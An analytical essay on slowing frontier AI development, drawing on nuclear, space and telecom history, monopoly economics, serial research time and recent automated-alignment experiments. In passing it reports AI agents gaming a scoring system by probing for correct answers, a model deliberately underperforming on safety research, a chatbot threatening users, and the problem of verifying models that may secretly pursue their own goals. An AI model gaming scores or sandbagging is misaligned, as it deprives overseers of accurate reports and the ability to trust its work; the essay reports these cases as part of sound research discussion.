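If a deal collapsed, the race could restart faster than before. Suppose governments sign when a dangerous system is two years away, then halt AI research for five years while the stock of chips grows by half each year. The stock would be 7.6 times as large when the deal broke down. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, developers would work about 2.8 times as fast and finish in roughly nine months. The deal would still have delayed the system by almost four years, but alignment researchers would have nine months with the most dangerous models instead of two years. If the stock instead grew at its recent rate of 2.5 times a year, it would be almost 100 times as large and the remaining work would take less than three months.

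A collapse of Plan A could be worse in one respect, because no company would be far enough ahead to slow down. The plan's backstop, mutually assured compute destruction, would leave few chips to race with. But it works only if a government is willing to attack another nuclear power during a crisis and its opponent believes it would.

The commenter who wrote about worn-out chips proposes that the United States, its allies and China destroy many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines those factories need. If the deal later failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, which would give them time to revive the agreement. Another commenter would build far fewer data centres and let algorithms improve slowly, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

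The AI Futures Project replies that the first idea is plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage in a world full of advanced AI, but might become the most powerful developer anywhere in a world without it. The commenter answers that a secret AI in a world without other advanced AI would also have fewer robots and data centres to take over, and that other countries would notice and bomb any attempt to build them.

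### Whether a slowdown rewards the least careful

Some critics think any slowdown would mainly help the developers who care least about safety, because they would look for loopholes and catch up while careful companies obeyed the rules. The commenter who wants to dismantle the chip industry imagines such a case under Plan A. An Indian company publishes too little about a new training method, and a lenient regulator approves it anyway. Companies in Europe and America copy the method before American officials can object. A month later, tests suggest that the method may make models more inclined to scheme, but by then everyone is using it, and the president is busy with other disputes. The commenter doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half through such rules, and expects the companies and countries most willing to get around them to gain an advantage.

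Plan A's openness is supposed to reduce this advantage, since rivals could copy whatever a rule-breaker discovered. But another commenter reports that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Limits on chips are a stronger reply to the objection, because a reckless company can hide a training method in a vague paper but can't train a large model without many chips, which inspectors can count. The objection is therefore strongest against rules about methods and against a slowdown that some developers are free to ignore.

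A project without China would be a slowdown of the second kind, but its advantage in chips would give it room to slow down. If it had America's 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and China had 10 percent, it could match China's entire stock with a seventh of its chips devoted to capabilities research, and use the rest for alignment research and customers. Capabilities research would then run at about 37 percent of full speed under the square-root rule. It is doubtful that the project could keep its lead at that pace, because Chinese developers have so far kept up better than would be expected from their share of chips. The project would have to watch their progress and speed up if the gap began to close.

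## What past technology monopolies did with their lead

A developer with a secure lead can slow down without being overtaken, but it may not want to, or it may waste the extra time. Few organisations have been far ahead of every rival in an important technology. The clearest case is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons.

### Building the bomb after Germany dropped out

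The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a programme on that scale, but the Allies were not sure of this until late 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, concluded that his work there had lost its purpose and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the Nuclear Museum, describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

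The others did not slow down. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after Germany surrendered. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Others hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan, and some thought the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

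The Manhattan Project kept its pace for about eight months after Germany, its only feared competitor, was no longer in the race. The United States was still fighting Japan, so this is a poor test of what a leader does in peacetime, but Japan had no realistic prospect of building a bomb.

### The lull of 1945 to 1947

Peace did slow the work. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives these figures:

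| Year | Weapons built | Weapons in stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 |
| 1950 | 264 | 299 |
| 1953 | 345 | 1,169 |

The United States could have built more atomic bombs than it did in 1946 and 1947. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) cites estimates from shortly after the war that the country could produce six uranium bombs and 10 to 12 plutonium bombs a year. At that rate it would have made 32 to 36 bombs over those two years, but it made 11.

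Nobody had planned this restraint. According to the Department of Energy's *Postscript*, the Army was a caretaker until a civilian agency could take over, and many scientists wanted to return to civilian work. The graphite in the plutonium reactors was swelling, so in March 1946 the Army put one of the three on standby and ran the other two at much lower power. Los Alamos lost so many experienced people that for a time it could not keep plutonium bombs ready for use. Meade explains in *The Postwar Laboratory* that Los Alamos had been created to help win the war and no longer had a formal reason to exist.

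The United States did very little with its atomic monopoly in the 17 months after the autumn of 1945. The scientists who advised the new Atomic Energy Commission reviewed that period in February 1947. Hewlett and Duncan report in *Atomic Shield* that, as Oppenheimer understood it, nobody had seriously explored new weapons, built a new reactor or organised a programme to develop one. The lull had delayed both peaceful and military uses of atomic energy.

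Even President Truman did not know how weak the American atomic monopoly was until the Atomic Energy Commission reported to him on 3 April 1947. The written report left the number of bombs blank because the commissioners considered it too secret to write down, so their chairman, David Lilienthal, told him the number aloud. The commissioners also reported that none of the bombs was assembled and that the civilian teams who knew how to assemble them had disbanded. Hewlett and Duncan write that Truman was visibly shocked.

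American officials also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Its spies had helped, though historians disagree about how much. *Espionage During the Manhattan Project* gives the usual estimate, that spying saved the Soviet Union three to five years, while David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* suggests one or two. If an AI project overestimated its lead in the same way and planned to slow down for most of it, a rival could catch up before the slowdown ended.

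### The Baruch Plan and the hydrogen bomb

The best use the United States could have made of its atomic monopoly was to prevent an arms race. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all atomic work that could threaten world security and would inspect and license the rest. Once an adequate system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge. The Soviet Union rejected the plan that summer as a trick to preserve the American monopoly.

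The order of the steps was a large part of the problem, since the United States would keep its bombs until the end. It also went on testing them, at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, two and a half weeks after Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the period from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other powerful technologies. In their abstract, reposted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they conclude that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

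An earlier offer might have had a better chance. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it and making them partners in controlling it. He persuaded President Roosevelt, but Winston Churchill refused. Ord thinks the plan would have given away little, because Soviet spies already had the secrets, though he is unsure that it would have prevented the Cold War. If Bohr was right about the timing, a leader should seek a deal before its lead becomes obvious, even though it knows least then about what it is giving up.

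The lull ended more than two years before any rival had a bomb. At the February 1947 meeting, Oppenheimer initially wanted to give reactors as high a priority as weapons. Enrico Fermi replied that the international situation was too dangerous, and the committee agreed almost unanimously, though Hewlett and Duncan say most members did so out of duty and without enthusiasm. Production then rose from four weapons in 1947 to 43 in 1948, as the Soviets took over Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. In May 1949, three months before the Soviet test, the military chiefs were already asking for far more bombs than the plants could make.

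The Soviet test then pushed the United States towards a much more powerful weapon. On 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that it was dissatisfied with the scale of bomb material production, but advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled the committee. On 31 January, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955.

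Herbert York, who directed one of the two American weapons laboratories in the 1950s, later argued in *The Advisors* that the United States could have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. It already had hundreds of ordinary atomic bombs, and York thought it could have caught up quickly if the Soviets had built a hydrogen bomb first. Truman had to decide without knowing how far the Soviets had got. Leaders of an AI project would face the same uncertainty about their rivals, and if AI could greatly speed up its own development, they might not be able to count on catching up.

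### The space programme after the Moon landing

The American space programme slowed far more, and for longer. NASA received about 4.4 percent of federal spending in 1966, 2.3 percent in 1969, when its astronauts reached the Moon, and 1 percent in 1975. More than half of the fall came before the landing, when Congress was paying for the Vietnam War and the Soviets no longer looked likely to reach the Moon first. In September 1969 a group led by the vice president proposed a space station, a Moon base and a flight to Mars, possibly in the 1980s. President Nixon approved only the space shuttle. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in December 1972, and no American went into space between July 1975 and April 1981.

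In this case a government let a technology advance more slowly for decades after beating its rival. But going to the Moon earned no money and gave little military advantage. Congress was cutting a cost, whereas governments that slowed AI would give up revenue, medical advances and possibly military power.

Winning the race did not make spaceflight reliably safer either. In January 1967, in the middle of the race, a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA flew no crews for the next 20 months while it redesigned the capsule. In January 1986, after the race had ended, the shuttle Challenger broke up after launch, killing seven. The presidential commission that investigated found that NASA had been under relentless pressure to fly more often because the country relied on the shuttle to launch satellites. NASA's promises to its customers and to Congress had hurried it as much as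 competition with the Soviets once had.

### Bell Labs

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network until 1984, is the usual example of a monopoly that used its security well. Regulators let it recover research costs from telephone bills, so its laboratory, Bell Labs, could spend many years on a problem. Its researchers invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published the mathematical theory of information there in 1948.

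Monopolies also had time to make equipment reliable. AT&T opened its first large electronic telephone exchange in 1965, after more than a decade of development, and designed it to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years. A company fighting for customers might have launched sooner and fixed faults afterwards, as critics say OpenAI does with AI.

AT&T was much slower to sell inventions that might disturb its business. One of its engineers had built a working answering machine by 1934, but the company shelved the research because managers worried that people would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded. Bell engineers proposed cellular telephones in 1947, but Americans could not buy the service until 1983. Regulators caused much of that delay by taking decades to assign radio frequencies.

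Watzinger and colleagues (2020) studied a 1956 legal settlement that forced AT&T to license its existing patents for free. Other companies' inventions increased for years afterwards, but only outside telecommunications. The researchers found no effect within telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. This suggests that the monopoly had been holding back other people's research as well as its own products.

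An AI monopoly that behaved like AT&T would release new systems slowly while its laboratory kept making discoveries. Slow releases would protect the public from faulty products but do little to delay an intelligence explosion, which could take place entirely inside the laboratory.

### Google and OpenAI before 2023

Google treated chatbots with some of AT&T's caution. In January 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot that it said could hold more sensible conversations than any other, but did not release a public demo because of concerns about safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and still offered the public almost no access. Google had held the technology back for almost three years when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, 68 days later.

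Google was protecting itself as well as the public. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to be more conservative than a small startup because errors could damage its reputation. Chatbots also threatened the search pages where Google sold most of its advertising. Google had not slowed its research, though. In April 2022 it described PaLM, a language model with about three times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3.

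OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 is a better example of a company putting time to use. During six months of testing before GPT-4's release in March 2023, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI retrained the model in response. By its own measurements, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for prohibited content. These gains mostly concerned misuse by customers and do not show that OpenAI had learned how to align much stronger systems.

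The wait was also incomplete, because Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before the official release. The chatbot insulted and threatened some users. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that forecasters hired by the company expected delaying the release another six months would reduce the risk of speeding up the AI race, but OpenAI released the model without that delay.

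Neither company had a true monopoly. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020, and several companies were training large models. But competition for the public's attention was weak until ChatGPT came out, and both companies waited longer before that than they usually did afterwards.

### What economists have found about monopoly and innovation

Economists have long argued about whether monopolies innovate less. John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", meaning that managers without competitors may prefer comfort to the effort of earning as much as possible. He gave no data, but later researchers tested the idea. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) studied American companies after state laws made hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers from being replaced. The protected managers paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new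 ones, and productivity fell. This is indirect evidence about monopoly, because takeovers are a different threat from competing products, but it suggests that an AI project under little pressure would put off difficult work of every kind, including alignment research.

Kenneth Arrow (1962) showed that even a hard-working monopolist can have less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Suppose the monopolist's product earns $100 million a year and a better one would earn $150 million. The monopolist would gain only $50 million by developing it, because the new product would replace the old, while a newcomer would gain the full $150 million. Economists call this the replacement effect. Igami (2017) estimated the size of this effect among makers of computer disk drives between 1981 and 1998. Established companies were slower than newcomers to adopt a smaller type of drive, and reluctance to undercut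 their own products explained at least 57 percent of the gap.

The effect can reverse when a newcomer is close. Suppose that if the newcomer innovated first, it would earn $90 million and the old company's profit would fall to $20 million. By innovating first, the old company would earn $150 million instead of $20 million, a gain of $130 million, which is more than the newcomer's $90 million. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) made this argument about patents, and it fits Google's behaviour well. Google had little to gain from chatbots until someone else had a popular one, and then they became urgent. An AI monopoly might likewise move slowly for years and then speed up as soon as an outsider came close.

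Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) tried to combine these effects. In their model, more competition pushes evenly matched companies to innovate more so they can escape it. A company that is behind may give up, because stiff competition would take away most of the profit from catching up. As competition increases, innovation should therefore rise and then fall, in an upside-down U. They found this pattern among 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were.

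Others have had trouble reproducing the result. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship in American data, and Correa (2012) found that the relationship in the original data was positive until the early 1980s and then disappeared. The leading AI companies are nearly level, so under the model, merging them would remove a strong motive for speed. But the model was built for ordinary industries, none of which resembled a worldwide monopoly run by governments. It also does not separate inventions that make a product safer from those that make it more powerful.

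### How much the cases can support

Each leader slowed some of its work after the pressure eased. The United States built fewer bombs, NASA sent fewer people into space, and AT&T and Google delayed products while their research continued. Only the first two are much like a slowdown in frontier AI development, and the nuclear slowdown lasted only about two years.

Four out of four would be weak evidence even if all four cases counted and had been picked at random. If only 47 percent of all such leaders slowed down, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of drawing four that did (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). The four are also not a random sample. They are famous, mostly American, and easy to recognise as monopolies because historians know how they ended. A leader that kept going at full speed and stayed ahead would be less likely to appear in such a list, which probably makes slowing down look more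 common than it is.

The cases are better evidence about how leaders use their time. The lull at Los Alamos produced almost nothing, because the people who could have used it had left and Congress had not decided what the laboratory was for. Bell Labs and the GPT-4 testers had staff, money and a definite task, and they got results. An international project would therefore do better to assign alignment researchers and computing power, and list the questions to work on, before a slowdown started. It would also need a rule for when to end the slowdown early, since the United States went back to building bombs in earnest when relations with the Soviet Union worsened, long before the Soviets had nuclear weapons.

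## Whether alignment research needs calendar time

Even a well-planned slowdown would gain little if alignment researchers could do the same work sooner by hiring more people. Some research divides easily, since a hundred people can test a hundred models at once. Other research must be done in sequence, because each step depends on the results of the last. Serial time is the calendar time those steps take, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it.

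Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks alignment has a lot of serial work left, meaning work that more people can't speed up. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) responds to capabilities researchers who defended their work by saying that it helped alignment even more than it advanced capabilities. Soares supposes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 come in five-year pieces that 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, which four people could work on in parallel but nobody could finish sooner. The work would be done with a year to spare if AGI were 26 years away, but it would not be done in time if capabilities research brought AGI two years closer, even if that research also completed all 900 of the divisible person-years.

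Soares thinks that studying how models behave can mostly be divided among many researchers, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals mostly has to happen in sequence. He draws on the history of mathematics and physics, and doubts that anyone could have reached general relativity without going away for years to rebuild the basic ideas. Fields also tend to grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and it can take a generation trained in them to see the mistake and replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people join. The later essay *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, and whether Anthropic is prepared for a pause of ten years or more.

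Capabilities research may be easier than alignment research to split among people working in parallel. One commenter on Soares's essay thinks that AGI mostly requires larger versions of existing systems and many small experiments, whereas alignment might need people more intelligent than any alive now. The commenter guesses that such people could exist as adults in about 30 years, and waiting for them to grow up would take serial time.

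Other commenters disagreed with Soares. One pointed out that his examples are all theoretical and that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as the fast technical progress of wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment is not yet engineering, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it. Another commenter doubted that researchers need a complete theory. They might only need methods good enough for the next generation of AI, which could then help them find methods for the one after. The commenter calls this "alignment escape velocity" and expects that even this alternative to decades of theory would require an agreement not to build AI more powerful than people know how to align.

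### How far extra labour can go

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with many processors, gives the limit on what extra labour can achieve. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *N* workers and the rest can't be divided at all, the job goes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If an alignment programme would take ten years with its present staff, and a fifth of that work is serial, then *p* is 0.8. With ten times the labour, *S* is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, and the programme takes 2.8 years. As *N* grows without limit, *p*/*N* approaches zero and *S* approaches five, so the programme would still take at least two years no matter how much labour was added.

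The same law applies to capabilities research. The table compares this alignment programme with a capabilities programme that would also last ten years, but in which only a tenth of the work is serial. The serial shares for both programmes are invented.

| Labour compared with today | Alignment (years) | Capabilities (years) | Alignment finishes late by (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
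| 10 times | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 times | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With today's labour, the alignment and capabilities programmes finish at the same time. If both receive ten times as much labour, alignment finishes almost eleven months after capabilities. A one-year delay to capabilities would be enough to close the gap at any level of labour. Soares thinks the serial part of alignment will take decades, in which case the necessary delay would also be decades long.

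Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers this limit on parallelization for research in general. A mild limit would slow an explosion of technological progress, and a severe one would prevent it. Epoch AI also points out that AI could speed up research without adding workers, for example if each system got better at choosing experiments. A researcher who finds the right idea in five attempts instead of ten has halved a serial step. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it treats the serial part as fixed.

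The law is also too optimistic because it assumes that workers never slow each other down. New colleagues need training, and a talented newcomer to alignment may start a separate line of research instead of speeding up an existing one.

### Whether time was worth anything in 2023

Calendar time also does little good if researchers have nothing useful to study. This is Amodei's objection to the 2023 calls for a pause, when models could not yet act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares work on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Grace listed a similar argument in 2022, that the best strategy might be to get as close as possible to dangerous AI, then stop and do the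 safety work.

This argument has some merit. A commenter on Soares's essay gives an example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Small networks that recognise handwritten digits learn internal features that people can't understand, but larger networks trained on photographs learn features that people can mostly understand. Nobody could have learned to interpret the larger networks' features by spending more years on the smaller ones.

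In the AI Futures Project's reply to Amodei's second essay, Lifland says that making the risk of catastrophe very small would take many years of slowdown. The group does not believe that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the safety research. Some of this disagreement is about the goal. If two extra years cut the risk from 30 percent to 10, both would be right, Amodei that the risk had fallen greatly and Lifland that it was still far too high. But Lifland reads Amodei as hoping for a very small risk too, so they also seem to disagree about how much work is left and how fast AI could do it.

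### Experiments with AI researchers

According to *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), AI companies mainly plan to solve alignment by having AI help with the research. If thousands of AIs can do in a week the research that people do in a year, calendar time may stop mattering much.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a 2025 attempt in which an AI system took on four research ideas and completed only one, which was about safety. The system tested whether measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning can detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick the model into breaking its rules. It found that this approach had basic limitations. The team estimated that AI did at least 95 percent of the experimental design, execution and writing, with people mostly helping to choose the hypothesis.

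By April 2026 the results were much stronger. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score was

performance gap recovered = (result − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

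where the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling were 80 percent, the people would have got the strong model to about 65 percent and the agents to about 79.

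The comparison is uneven, because the people only tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. Some agents abused this to find the correct answers, changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks the agents found. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they did not apply it well.

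Wen and colleagues say that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But even on their small models, a training run took up to two hours. Ten experiments that each depended on the last could therefore take 20 hours no matter how many agents were used, and far longer on a frontier model.

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could fix ten common faults in AI models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, training a small model for about half an hour per attempt. The best methods closed from 26 percent (for sycophancy) to 96 percent (for exploiting flaws in a goal) of the gap to a perfect score. They also improved results on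 tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to come up with an idea. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

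They also had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the safety gap on the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is the best evidence so far that AI can do a real company's alignment work quickly, but it covers only faults that people already know how to measure. The title of a revised version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reflects this limit.

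Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Each agent worked on one question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on running the model. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, answered criticism by adding caveats, and spent less than half their budgets. More calendar time would not have helped them, since they did not use what they had. This is early evidence, because the agents produced only two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Companies have also released stronger models since.

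*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people still played a pivotal part in creating new benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that agents did no better when they started from a human idea. The likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues had already chosen the benchmarks. People seem to matter more for deciding what to measure than for finding ways to improve the score.

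Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects AI to take over experiments first. Designing good measures is part of conceptual research, which is harder to automate because there is no reliable way to tell whether it has made progress. For example, no test can show that a new definition of alignment is the right one in the way a computer can check a proof. Cotton-Barratt notes that an AI able to automate alignment experiments would have nearly all the skills needed to automate capabilities research. The extra labour would therefore reach alignment and capabilities research at about the same time, as in the table, and the one with more serial work would fall behind.

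Alignment might even receive less of it. According to frmsaul, OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks.

These experiments also weaken Amodei's comparison with bacteria. Most of the experiments tested methods on models with a few billion parameters or fewer, much weaker than GPT-4 was in 2023. Researchers in 2023 already had strong enough models to experiment on, but they lacked agents that could do the work. But the half-point result on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that a method developed on weak models may need a lot more work on strong ones.

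### When people become the slow step

If AI does the experiments, people still have to understand the results and decide whether to trust them. This is manageable for now. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the AI agents' methods than they would have needed to invent the methods themselves, but they expect later ideas to be harder to verify.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why checking alignment research could become the bottleneck even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Developers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to betray them just to see whether it would. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves. People often misjudge such evidence in consistent ways. Because the AIs learn from human approval,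 the mistakes they still make will tend to be the ones that people miss.

Combining the evidence is a separate problem. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and that ten AI-written papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten rest on one assumption that still has a 10 percent chance of being false, and they provide no evidence if it is false, the chance is about 5 percent, fifty times higher. A reviewer who checked each paper separately could find no errors and still miss that they all depend on the same assumption.

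Much of the checking can be divided among reviewers. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods. At an hour each, one reviewer would need about 40 weeks to read them, while forty reviewers would need about a week. Judging what all the evidence means is harder to divide, because someone has to understand enough of it to notice shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI condense a large body of research into a few new results that people could check more easily, but reviewers would then have to trust that the AI had kept the important parts.

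The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine is also designed to proceed in sequence. Each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe, and developers deploy the next one only when the evidence is good enough. If there were eight generations between today's models and superintelligence, and people took three months to review each, the reviews alone would take two years, even if AI did everything else instantly. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would cover most of each review. A company in a close race would be tempted to cut the review to a few days or let the AI decide. Letting the AI decide would remove the human bottleneck, but people would first have to establish that the AI was trustworthy.

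Experiments can be slow as well. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only after agents have worked for days, so researchers would need many long runs to study them. In their own experiment, five agents trying 150 methods at half an hour each needed about 15 hours of training time. At three days per method, the same search would take 90 days. Running 150 agents at once would cut this to three days, but no agent could learn from another's results. Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities because capabilities researchers get feedback more easily.

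### Where the time went in three earlier methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most successful alignment method so far, took about five years to go from idea to mass use. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first is trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) cites the papers that developed the method. Christiano and colleagues introduced it for deep learning in 2017, using video games and simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues used it to make models follow instructions in 2022. ChatGPT, which relied on it, came out that November.

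Researchers spent some of those five years waiting for language models good enough to be worth training this way. If AI development had stopped in 2018, they could have refined the method on video games but would have learned little about how it works in a chatbot. The rest of the time seems to have gone to work that had to be done in order, because each project built on the one before. Paul Christiano and Amodei both co-wrote the first three papers, so a second team could not simply have done the later ones in parallel.

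This history counts somewhat against Amodei's 2023 view. He helped develop the method on systems far weaker than the ones he compares to bacteria, and it still became the standard way to train chatbots. The method also made models more useful to customers, which many alignment methods don't, so companies had a strong commercial reason to hurry through the last steps. A method that only made models safer might have taken longer.

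The problem that Wen and colleagues gave their agents, training strong models with weak teachers, has a shorter history. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI posed it in December 2023, about nine months after the best-known call for a pause, and introduced the score the agents later maximised. The agents came close to a perfect score 28 months later, after five days of work, so most of that time was spent waiting for AI that could do the research. But the agents could start only because people had already defined the problem and the score, using the models of 2023. Researchers still have to get the method to work on production models, and for that they need access to strong models as well as time.

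The best support for Soares's view comes from a group of methods from 2018 for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge. In one, debate, two AIs argue and a human decides who is right. The others break a hard task into pieces that people can check, or have AI help people evaluate AI. Eight years later, Bowkis and colleagues, including debate's co-inventor Geoffrey Irving, write that it is still unclear whether any of these methods would work for alignment research. They say the existing versions assume a person can judge each piece correctly, and that none has a satisfactory way to recombine the pieces when the evidence overlaps.

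Eight years without a solution doesn't prove that the remaining work is serial, because few people worked on these methods in the early years, models that could argue well became available only recently, and the problem may have no solution. Still, researchers have had strong models for several years and funding has grown quickly, and they haven't found the missing idea. Nobody knows whether finding it will take one year or twenty, so an agreement with a fixed end date could expire first.

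## At which level of AI capability extra time is worth most

A project without rivals could slow down at any point on the way to superintelligence. If it can delay for two years, it could use that time now, with existing models, or later, with stronger ones. Stronger models can do more of the alignment research, and their faults are more like those that would matter in a superintelligence. But they are more dangerous to keep running while the research goes on.

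As an example with invented figures, suppose the project has 24 months to spend at one of three levels of AI capability. One unit of research is what the project achieves in a month with today's models.

| Level at which the project pauses | Research per month | Research in 24 months | Risk of catastrophe per month | Risk over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models | 1 | 24 | 0% | 0% |
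| Models that do much of the research | 4 | 96 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| Models as good as the best researchers | 10 | 240 | 1% | 21% |

The research is meant to make the final step to superintelligence safer, so the best level for a pause depends on how risky that step is. Suppose the step's risk starts at 50 percent and every 100 units of research halve it. The combined risk of the pause and the final step is then 42 percent with a pause at today's level, 27 percent at the middle level and 29 percent at the top level. If the final step's risk starts at 90 percent, the combined figures are 76, 48 and 35 percent, and the top level is clearly best.

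If these figures are right, people who expect alignment to be very hard should prefer a late pause, but many of them want to stop now because they don't believe the figures.

### Stopping now

Scher and colleagues want to stop now because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will acquire dangerous abilities. A project that moved up to the middle level expecting a monthly risk of 0.1 percent might instead face 1 percent. In the example that starts at 50 percent, its overall risk would then be 42 percent, so it would have gained nothing by moving up.

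Scher and colleagues also doubt that stronger AI would do enough of the research. The first systems as capable as people may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and systems that could do so would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need these systems either to be aligned already or to do useful work despite being misaligned. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely at first glance. Some other supporters of Plan S think AI is improving mainly at work that was never a bottleneck for alignment. If they are right, productivity stays close to 1 at every capability level, and moving to a higher level adds only risk.

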